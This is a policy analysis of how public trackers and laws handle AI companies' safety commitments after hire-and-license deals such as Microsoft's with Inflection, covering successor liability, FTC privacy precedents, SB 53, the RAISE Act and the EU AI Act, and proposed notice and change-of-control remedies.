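Inflection AI lost nearly all its staff and 01.AI lost people who had trained its largest models, but the main public trackers of AI safety commitments record neither change. The British government still lists both companies as Seoul signatories. METR reported in 2025 that neither had published a safety framework, but it did not say why and seems to have dropped that information in 2026. In the most detailed study of the White House commitments, researchers credited Inflection with an empowered safety team based on a policy the company wrote before Microsoft hired its staff.

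### The British government's list

The UK government keeps a log of changes to its page on the Seoul commitments. In June 2026 the log had two entries, one for the page's publication on 21 May 2024 and one for the addition of companies on 7 February 2025. It had none for a withdrawal, a change at a company or a missed deadline. The government still described the signatories as "leading AI organisations".

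The February entry shows that officials could edit the list when they had reason to. The deadline for safety frameworks passed three days later, an obvious time to note who had published one. Officials may have asked the companies privately, and the page doesn't commit them to monitoring anyone. But someone relying on the page would learn only that Inflection had signed, not that it had already lost its team or that it later missed the deadline.

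Copies of the list can be even less complete. The summary in AGORA, a policy database, is based on a copy from September 2024, before 01.AI joined, though it refers readers to the official page for the current version.

The Midas Project, a campaign group, supplied some of the missing information. It released a Seoul Commitment Tracker soon after the deadline and announced its findings on 19 February 2025. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), which reposted the announcement, most companies had failed to keep at least part of the promise. The group named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI as examples. It referred to 16 signatories, although there were 20 by then, so it may not have assessed 01.AI.

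In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, cited this tracker when describing what happened after the deadline. The agency probably had no official record to use instead.

### METR's lists

METR kept a clearer record than the government did. In March 2025, it accounted for all 20 signatories. Eleven had published a framework and seven had not, including Inflection, 01.AI and Nvidia. METR described the other two separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI. By December 2025, METR had moved Nvidia to the companies with a framework, but not Inflection or 01.AI.

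METR's 2025 list did not judge the quality of the frameworks, but it was still useful because it showed whether every signatory had a safety plan. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had complained that people looked only at whether companies had such plans and paid almost no attention to what the documents said or whether the companies followed them.

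METR explained unusual cases in its notes on IBM and Samsung, but it listed Inflection and 01.AI beside Mistral AI without indicating that they had missed the deadline in different circumstances. It could have added a sentence saying that Microsoft had hired Inflection's staff before Inflection signed, or that 01.AI had left the training of very large models to Alibaba. METR's stated aim was to make published policies easier to compare and criticise, so it had no particular reason to investigate who still worked at a company that had not published one.

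The list seems to have changed in 2026. METR's *Published company policies* no longer appears to name the signatories without a framework, either in a version that shows Anthropic's April 2026 policy or in a later update. The update has a detailed history of Anthropic's policy that covers nine versions since September 2023. Elsewhere on its website, METR describes the resource as a list of companies' safety policies, without mentioning the Seoul commitments.

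A list of policies does not include companies that never wrote one. If METR has removed the names, its list no longer shows that Inflection promised a framework.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) mentions all 20 signatories but analyses only the twelve that had published policies. Nine of those policies set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Eight set conditions for halting development.

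| | Share of published policies | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 75% | 45% |
| Conditions for halting development | 67% | 40% |

In the second column, IBM's and Samsung's documents are assumed to contain nothing similar. METR discloses which policies it counted. The first column is the right one for studying what policies contain, but the second is needed to check whether companies kept the Seoul commitments.

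### Scores for the White House commitments

In February 2024, a month before Microsoft's deal, one researcher tested how well AI companies received reports of flaws in their systems by reading each company's procedures and submitting trial reports. Microsoft scored 18 out of 20, Scale AI scored 4, and Inflection scored 16, placing fifth of the 16 organisations tested. A company could have scored 17 just by listing an email address and answering its messages, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of a company's safety work.

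The test shows how Inflection responded while it still had its original staff. Repeating the test a few months later would have shown whether the remaining company still responded, without requiring access to internal documents.

That July, on the commitments' first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. According to Wang and colleagues, only Inflection did not reply. It may have had nothing to report, or it may have had no one free to answer, since it had recently been down to 12 people.

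Wang and colleagues' study is the fullest comparison of the signatories. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on the 30 indicators, using public information available by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Microsoft scored 73.3% and Inflection 36.7%, while the average was about 53%.

The researchers scored the remaining company, in principle. For indicators about a particular model, they used Inflection 3.0, which the new management had released that October. But Inflection's 11 points depended very little on what the new team had done.

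| What Inflection got credit for | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 4 | Automatic, because its main models made neither |
| Bug bounty, known limitations, prohibited uses, empowered safety team, child protection | 5 | Mostly company documents from 2023 |
| Joining a forum on safety standards | 1 | Membership of a US government consortium, which all 16 companies had |
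| Describing the model's capabilities | 1 | Examples of Pi 3.0's answers |

Only the last point clearly rests on something the new team published, and every company in the study got it.

The point for an empowered safety team is the most misleading. The researchers required evidence of a named team with the resources and authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection met that standard. Inflection qualified because of what its October 2023 policy said about its safety team's powers. By the end of 2024, nearly everyone who had worked under that policy had left, but Inflection kept the point. Any safety staff who moved to Microsoft joined a company that didn't get the point, because the researchers found no evidence that it had empowered such a team.

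Inflection may have built a new team with similar powers by then, but a policy from 2023 can't show whether it did. The evidence for the bug bounty can't show whether Inflection had one by then either, because it was the closed pilot that the old team had described.

The study's rules on evidence are part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had disclosed about themselves and excluded news reports, so that each company controlled its own score. This treats companies equally, but it rewards a company for leaving an old policy in place after the people it describes have gone. The researchers' reasons for Inflection's scores do not mention Microsoft's deal, although the rules did not strictly prevent them from considering it, because Inflection had announced the change itself.

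The study also can't show how the staff who moved worked at their new employer. For Microsoft, the researchers looked at the Phi-4 model. Suleyman's division did not begin public testing of its first foundation model until August 2025, eight months after the study's cut-off date.

Scale AI's score is easier to interpret because the evidence ends about six months before Meta's investment. The score is 36.7% in the study's text but 40% in a chart. The chart seems to include a point for sharing safety information with other companies that Scale did not receive in the researchers' detailed notes. Scale got credit for safety research but not for an empowered safety team, even though it had already opened SEAL, its safety laboratory. A new study using the same indicators could show whether Scale's public record has changed since the deal.

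### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies using 37 indicators, one of which concerns the Seoul commitments.

The nine, which the institute describes as leading AI companies, do not include Inflection, Adept or Character.AI, and neither did the eight it assessed in November 2025. Of the firms that hired from startups in these deals, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud are in the index, but Microsoft and Amazon are not. The index therefore covers neither the startup nor the firm that hired from it in the Inflection and Adept deals.

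The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) omits 14 of the 20 companies that signed the commitments, though it includes DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, both marked "Not Signed".

Being included in the index can make a missed promise more visible. Mistral AI and Inflection both signed in May 2024, missed the deadline for a framework, and still had none in December 2025. The institute added Mistral to the index in 2026, ranked it last with an F, and recommended that it publish a full framework. Inflection received no grade or recommendation.

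Even for the companies it covers, the index has not always been reliable about which have a framework. In November 2025 the institute credited Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, with a published framework. A month later METR listed the company among those without one, and in July 2026 the institute wrote that Z.ai had no published framework. The November entry may have relied on the company's own survey answers, since the institute used such answers to judge how far other companies had implemented their frameworks.

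The institute has better reasons to leave out Inflection than Character.AI. In 2026 it added an indicator on how companies handle harm that their systems caused or allegedly caused, and it discussed the growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots in its introduction. Character.AI ran the app at issue in one of the best-known cases and was a defendant alongside Google. The index grades Google, through Google DeepMind, but not Character.AI.

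### Should trackers follow only the leading companies?

Researchers have good reasons to concentrate on the most capable developers, whose models are likely to pose severe risks first. Careful assessment also takes a lot of work, so assessing Inflection leaves less time for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The leading companies also need watching. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The finding drew press coverage, including Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A missed deadline at Inflection would probably have received less attention, and it matters less to the public than a weaker promise from a company building the most powerful models.

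But reviewers could criticise those four companies because each had published a promise that could be compared with a later version. Inflection never wrote a framework, so reviewers can't make that comparison. If trackers then drop companies without frameworks, those companies are forgotten and avoid the bad publicity that others get for publishing a policy and later weakening it. A small signatory can appear on a government list beside the industry's leaders and lose little by ignoring what it signed.

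Choosing companies by the power of their models also misses products such as companion chatbots, which can endanger a vulnerable user even if they run on models much weaker than the leading ones.

The defence is therefore convincing for detailed grading but not for basic records. METR's 2025 list showed that a company had no framework just by naming it, and a note about a deal would have added one line. The UK government is in the best position to keep such a record, because it already maintains the list of signatories and could ask each company for an annual update. If a company stopped building frontier models, the government could keep it on the list and add the date and the company's explanation.

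To get better information from companies, Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after making their commitments. On that schedule, Inflection would have published a report on its White House commitments in January 2024, two months before Microsoft's deal, while the people who had done the work were still there to write it.

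## Whether the law makes a safety promise follow the people or the technology

Under US law, a startup's safety promise normally stays with the startup, even when most of its staff and a copy of its technology go to another firm. Courts sometimes hold a buyer responsible for a seller's obligations, but the usual grounds for doing so fit a hire-and-license deal badly because the startup still exists and owns its technology. Privacy promises have stronger protection because the FTC expects companies to honour them after a merger. The newer AI laws in California, New York and the EU apply to whoever trains or sells a model, so their duties do not transfer when staff change employer.

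### When a buyer takes on a seller's obligations

A firm that buys a company's property, but not its shares, can usually leave the debts behind. West, in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*, describes four exceptions that most states recognise. A buyer can become responsible if:

- it agreed to take on the obligation, expressly or by implication
- the sale amounts to a merger in practice (a de facto merger)
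- the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller
- the parties used the sale as a fraudulent way to escape the seller's liabilities

West's main example is a dispute over office rent. Two firms bought the American assets of the company that made Hunter wellington boots, but neither took over the lease on its New York offices. When the rent stopped, the landlord sued both buyers. A trial court dismissed the claim, but an appeal court revived it in 2025 because the buyers might be a mere continuation of the old company. The court has not decided whether they owe the rent, but the case shows that the exceptions can apply to an ordinary contract as well as to injuries from a faulty product.

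Successor liability can pass on only what the seller already owed. Inflection's promises to governments and the public were voluntary, and it is hard to identify anyone who could have sued the company for failing to publish a safety paper. A user harmed by a chatbot has a stronger claim, because ordinary injury law applies whether or not the company promised anything. Even if a safety promise were as binding as a lease, the exceptions would rarely transfer it to the receiving firm.

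None of the published deals includes an agreement to take on safety promises, so a court would have to infer one. New York courts look for conduct showing that the buyer intended to pay the seller's debts. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, they infer this intent more readily if the sale leaves the seller a "mere shell" whose creditors may have no remedy. That helps a claimant against a firm that hired nearly all of a startup's staff. But Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) describes an Ohio case in which buying a warranty list did not by itself make the buyer responsible for the warranties. Hiring the people who wrote a safety policy seems an even weaker sign that the firm agreed to follow it.

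A de facto merger usually requires the two businesses to have combined in substance. According to Freshfields, states look at whether the owners stayed the same, the seller dissolved, its business continued under the buyer, and the buyer took on its liabilities. Inflection's business arguably did continue at Microsoft, and the British regulator reached a similar conclusion under its own merger law. But Inflection did not dissolve, and the reported plan was to repay its investors, not give them Microsoft shares. Several US senators have called hire-and-license deals "de facto mergers", but their complaint was about competition, and the phrase does not mean that the deals meet this test.

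The New York test for a mere continuation has five factors, and Microsoft's deal clearly meets only one of them.

| Factor | Microsoft and Inflection |
|---|---|
| The buyer got all or nearly all the assets | No, Inflection kept ownership of its technology |
| The sale effectively ended the seller | No, Inflection still runs Pi |
| The buyer took the same or a similar name | No |
| The buyer kept some officers, directors or employees | Yes, nearly all the staff |
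| The buyer continued the same business | Partly, since the team went on building chatbots, but for Microsoft's own products |

Other states are stricter. West reports that Texas has abolished the de facto merger and mere continuation exceptions by statute. In Delaware, the buyer must be a continuation of the same legal entity, with only one company left at the end, whereas a hire-and-license deal leaves two. Ohio's courts refused in 1993 to widen the mere continuation exception for contract claims, warning that this would nearly erase the difference between buying assets and buying shares (judgment reproduced in Hall Approved's *Welco Industries, Inc. v. Applied Companies*).

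Fraud is no easier to show. One speaker on Cornerstone Research's panel said these deals let buyers avoid a startup's liabilities, but that is an ordinary and lawful reason to buy assets instead of shares. The court in the Hunter case saw no sign of fraud, since nothing suggested that the buyers had underpaid or concealed the sale. Microsoft reportedly paid $650 million and announced the hiring publicly. Creditors would have a better argument if a startup passed nearly all the money to its investors and then could not pay its debts. Even then, West points out, the usual remedy is to recover the money, not to make the buyer responsible for the seller's other obligations.

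California also has a product-line exception, which applies when a firm buys a manufacturing business and keeps making its products with no outward sign of a new owner, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Chart Presents State-by-State Policy With Case Citations* (2016). In a hire-and-license deal the product usually stays with the startup, so the exception would usually not cover the hiring firm. It would fit the buyer of Character.AI's app better, although a sale through a bankruptcy court can protect a buyer from claims that an ordinary sale would not.

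A receiving firm faces more risk when the startup can no longer pay. Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements* warns of this in asset purchases generally, and the warning probably applies most to Disney because of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Disney and its new employees asked the bankruptcy court for legal releases, which suggests that their lawyers did not think the deal's structure fully protected their clients.

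### Why privacy promises survive a merger

In February 2014 Facebook announced that it would buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp had promised its users more privacy than Facebook gave its own. That April the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote to both companies about those promises (Rich, 2014). According to the FTC's press release, she told them that WhatsApp had to keep its promises whoever owned it, and that if it broke them after the purchase, both companies could be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. She also told them that they needed users' active consent before materially changing how they used data that WhatsApp had already collected.

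The FTC's staff turned this into general guidance on 25 March 2015. They wrote that a purchase "doesn't nullify the privacy promises made when the data was first collected", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Benton Institute's *Mergers and privacy promises* reproduces part of the guidance, which lets a buyer either keep the seller's promise or ask the people who were given it for permission to do something else.

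Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *FTC Cautions on Use of Consumer Data Following Business Acquisitions* traces the position to the 2000 case of Toysmart, a failed online toy shop. In a later case, a bankrupt magazine agreed to destroy its readers' personal information before selling its other assets, because the FTC had objected to the information being transferred. Hunton, a law firm, concludes that a privacy promise can count even if the company made it outside its formal privacy policy. A promise in a blog post or a letter to subscribers may therefore be enough.

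This approach suits personal data because a company collects each record under particular terms, and those terms can stay attached to it when it passes to a new owner. The FTC can identify the people who received the promise, and those people can give or refuse consent. Requiring a company to stop using the data or delete it is a workable remedy. Nobody needs to prove that the seller's employees moved, because the duty concerns what happens to the records.

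A promise to test models lacks most of these features. It concerns work the company has yet to do, and no user handed anything over in return for it. It is unclear who could release the company from the promise. The remedy is also harder, since a regulator can much more easily order a company to delete a database than order a company of 12 people to build an independent safety team.

The privacy rule still covers part of a hire-and-license deal. If a startup gave the receiving firm its users' conversations, the firm would have to respect the terms under which the startup collected them. A model the startup trained on those conversations is a harder case, because the licence may transfer what the model learned without transferring any records. Pi's users and their data stayed with Inflection, so the WhatsApp rule gives them little claim against Microsoft.

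The WhatsApp case also shows how weak a warning can be. In 2016, little more than two years after the FTC's letter, WhatsApp revised its policy and gave users 30 days to opt out. The Center for Digital Democracy (2016) and others complained that WhatsApp had buried the changes in a long document and reversed the promises it made while regulators were considering the purchase. Those promises were among the clearest and best publicised in the industry. The FTC had asked for active consent, but an opt-out puts the burden on users who may never read the notice.

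### Could the FTC treat a safety pledge as deceptive?

Section 5 covers more than privacy. The FTC can act against a statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Whether a chatbot's maker watches for dangerous conversations could easily affect a parent's choice.

Inflection's 2024 claim that Pi kept "extraordinary safety standards" is probably too vague to support an FTC deception case. Its October 2023 promise of safety staff on call around the clock is specific enough for the FTC to check against staff records. But a company does not deceive anyone by making a promise honestly and failing to keep it later. The FTC would need evidence that Inflection never meant to keep the promise or kept advertising the monitoring after it had stopped. An old policy could support a case if users could still see it online and it was still presented as current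 practice.

Promises to governments raise a further difficulty because consumers were not their main audience. A business customer that chose Inflection because of the Seoul list might argue that the company misled it by signing after its team had left, but it would be hard to show that ordinary users of Pi had heard of the list.

The receiving firm would generally be legally responsible only for its own statements. Facebook's position differed because it was buying control of WhatsApp, had told users that WhatsApp's practices would continue, and was already under an FTC order about privacy. Microsoft did not buy control of Inflection or publicly promise that Pi would stay the same. Its position would be much closer to Facebook's if it had announced that Inflection's safety policy would continue.

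The FTC could also argue that dropping a safeguard was unfair, even if no one had lied. IAPP describes cases in which the agency treated changes to how companies used old data as unfair, even though the companies' policies had reserved the right to make changes. The FTC would have to show that dropping the safeguard caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid, and that no benefits outweighed that harm. If a new owner quietly let children back into Character.AI's open-ended chats, that might meet the test, but failing to publish a research paper would not.

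The FTC has started to look at AI safety as a consumer matter. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was investigating leading AI laboratories and METR, the nonprofit that lists safety frameworks. The next month, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told CBS News that the subject was possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Marketing material would let the FTC compare what the companies advertised with what they did.

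The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI concerns consumer risks, not hire-and-license deals. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that in early October the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. Engadget also reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October. If either effort succeeds, a company that makes a specific safety claim and then loses the staff behind it will have a stronger reason to correct the claim.

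### What binding AI laws do when staff or models move

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models all attach duties to companies and their models, largely regardless of who employs the people who built them. The EU duties began to apply in August 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too late for the deals involving Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Scale. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

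| Law | Who has the duties | If the model moves | If only staff move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A developer that trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The fullest duties need over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | No express rule for transfers | Duties stay with the old company, and the new employer has them for models it trains |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | A developer that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Duties move if the developer transfers all its intellectual property rights and keeps none | Duties stay with the old company |
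| EU AI Act | A provider, which develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name | A firm that markets it under its own name, or modifies it heavily, may become a provider | Duties stay with the provider |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and whether a developer counts as large depends partly on its revenue. If a large firm bought a startup outright, the two would be affiliates and their revenue would be counted together. After a hire-and-license deal they are still separate companies, so a startup with little revenue stays below the threshold no matter how much its former employees' new employer earns. The models that Inflection and Adept built before their deals were probably too small to qualify anyway.

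California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their own frameworks, although the law excuses statements they made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This rule is similar to the deception rule in Section 5, but it doesn't require proof that a consumer relied on the statement. A developer that kept advertising a safety team after the whole team had resigned would clearly risk violating it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

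The transfer rule most relevant to these deals is in New York's 2025 bill, which would have moved responsibility for a model to another company only if the developer gave up all its rights to it. A non-exclusive licence would not have triggered the rule, because the startup keeps ownership. Microsoft could have licensed a frontier model from Inflection and hired most of the people who made it, and Inflection would still have been the developer responsible for that model. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the clause is a better guide to how legislators think about transfers than to what the law will require of companies in 2027.

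In Europe, a receiving firm that released a licensed model under its own name would probably become its provider. If the firm modified the model first, it would generally count as a provider under the European Commission's guidelines once the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A firm that kept the licensed model for internal research might have no duties. The startup would keep its duties for the version it had already put on the market, even if none of its remaining staff knew how to document it.

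The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show they comply with the act, comes closest to dealing with a mass departure. Signatories with the most powerful models promise to give people responsibility for systemic risks and the resources to manage them. They also promise to reassess their safety framework if they have reason to think their ability to follow it has materially weakened. Losing most of the safety staff should count as such a reason. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were among the first signatories in 2025, but Meta refused to sign and none of the five startups was on that first list.

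Laws on companion chatbots, such as the California law behind Inflection's suicide protocol, handle these deals better because they apply to whoever operates the service, so the duty stays with the product when the staff leave. They would not help with an abandoned model such as Adept's Fuyu-8B, which thousands of people can run without going through a service.

### Where the antitrust inquiries stand

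US merger law could at least force companies to disclose these deals before they take effect. The law covers the acquisition of "any part of the assets" of another company, and firms must generally report deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*. Whether job offers and a non-exclusive licence count as acquiring assets is unsettled. Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* adds that companies may not structure a deal to avoid reporting it, and that antitrust agencies can challenge even deals that companies did not have to report.

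Officials have become more critical. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called the deals a "red flag", and FTC commissioner Mark Meador worries that large firms hire talented people mainly to keep them away from rivals. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency might issue guidance within months, but Mondaq's July overview mentioned none. The European Commission has encouraged national authorities to refer such deals to it when the deals fall below the normal thresholds.

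The most advanced known US inquiry concerns Groq, a maker of AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and chief operating officer. The Justice Department opened an investigation soon afterwards and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to The Indian Express's *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. The article's anonymous sources expected a fine at most, not an order to undo the deal, and said the department might find no wrongdoing. Mogin Law's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives reported values for the deal of about $17 billion and $20 billion.

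A fine might not change much. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) describes a recent $12 million penalty against two other companies, Edwards and Genesis, for breaking the merger notification rules. The facts were different, but a penalty of that size would be less than 0.1% of the Groq deal's value. A clear ruling that such deals must be reported would matter more, because the agencies could then ask questions before the staff moved.

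Those questions might still not include safety promises. There is no public sign that any merger authority has considered what happens to them. The British decision on Inflection did not mention the company's commitments, and the Groq inquiry reportedly concerns whether Nvidia avoided antitrust scrutiny. An FTC (2025) staff report on investments and partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers looked at OpenAI and Anthropic, not at startups that had lost their staff.

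Lawyers have had a similar argument about privacy. *The Proper Role of Privacy in Merger Review* (Tucker, 2015) argued that antitrust law gives the agencies no power to block a merger over privacy alone. But *Mergers Blocked by the FTC Over Potential Privacy Concerns?* (Hine, 2015) reported that an FTC official had said that year that the agency could consider privacy if companies competed on it. By the same reasoning, a merger that removed an unusually careful chatbot could reduce quality even if the price stayed at zero. A competitor told the British regulator that safety mattered in a chatbot, which gives this argument some support. The argument would protect safety only where customers could choose between safer and less safe products, and Pi's small market share would have made it a poor test case.

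Regulators can set conditions on matters other than price when they have the power and the will. Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery closed in October 2026 after a settlement with 12 state attorneys general that included an independent editorial board for CBS and CNN, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). An independent board of journalists is much like an independent safety team. But the states had leverage because they had sued to stop the merger, and nobody in the United States had similar leverage over Microsoft and Inflection.

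### Possible remedies

The least burdensome remedy is for a voluntary commitment to require a signatory to notify the government that keeps the list of signatories if it loses the staff responsible for safety or stops building frontier models. The test for staff losses should be whether the people or roles named in the safety framework are still in place. The number of departures would be a poor trigger, because a startup can lose a quarter of its staff without losing any safety work, while the loss of three people can leave nobody to do it. The firm that hires the staff should share the duty to give notice, since a startup with a dozen employees may forget or have no lawyer to remind it.

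Besides notice, the commitments need a change-of-control clause, a term that sets out who owes what when a company changes hands. The usual clause applies when most of the voting shares change hands, so it would have missed all of these deals, including Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale. A useful clause would also apply when a firm licenses a signatory's main technology and hires the team behind it. It could be modeled on the FTC's guidance on data. The receiving firm would either adopt the promise for the licensed models or state publicly that it would not, and the startup would explain which promises it could still keep. A false statement by either company could then expose that company to a deception claim.

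Products and models still in use need a named party to look after them. For Pi, that party would answer reports and keep the monitoring running. For Fuyu-8B, it could do less but could still publish warnings and provide files in a safer format. The licence fee could pay for this. Round-the-clock cover takes a little over four full-time employees. At $300,000 each a year, they would cost about $1.3 million, or 0.2% of what Microsoft reportedly paid in the Inflection deal. Independent testing and reviews of new models would cost more.

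Merger agencies could also check promises before clearing a deal. EPIC (2015), a privacy group, and 26 experts urged the FTC to enforce companies' privacy commitments before it approved mergers. The same approach could work for safety commitments, but only if the companies had to report the deal. The agencies would also have to judge safety policies, which competition lawyers have little training to do.

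The main economic objection is that new duties could make these deals less attractive to buyers. Adept was struggling to pay for its research, and an extra liability might have led Amazon to offer less or to hire the founders without buying a licence, leaving the remaining company with even less money to maintain its models. Ohio's court similarly warned that a wider rule on successor liability would discourage the sale of companies' assets. This is a good argument against making a receiving firm responsible for everything a startup ever promised, but a much weaker one against requiring a notice or setting aside a small part of a very large fee.

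Labour mobility is a more serious concern. Nvidia defended the Groq deal by citing the rights of "inventors and workers to pursue their dreams", and California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A law that made safety promises follow individual employees would penalise people for having worked on safety. Employers might avoid hiring a startup's safety researchers if those researchers brought obligations with them and the startup's engineers did not.

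Lawmakers could avoid most of that problem by attaching duties to the licence, the payment and any promise not to sue, rather than to the hiring. Employees could still resign and work wherever they liked, and a firm that merely recruited them would have no such duties. A firm that also wanted the startup's technology and a promise not to sue would have to say what it planned to do about the startup's safety promises. Some firms might drop the licence to escape the duty, but Microsoft insisted on a waiver of claims before it made its job offers, so it evidently valued that protection.

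Stronger duties could also discourage companies from promising anything. Adept and Character.AI, which had promised little before their deals, would have had few promises to report or transfer, while Inflection would have had many. A voluntary scheme therefore cannot add much heavier duties to promises without driving away the companies most willing to be specific. Laws such as SB 53 avoid this by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework, but their thresholds exclude most startups of the kind large firms have been hiring from.
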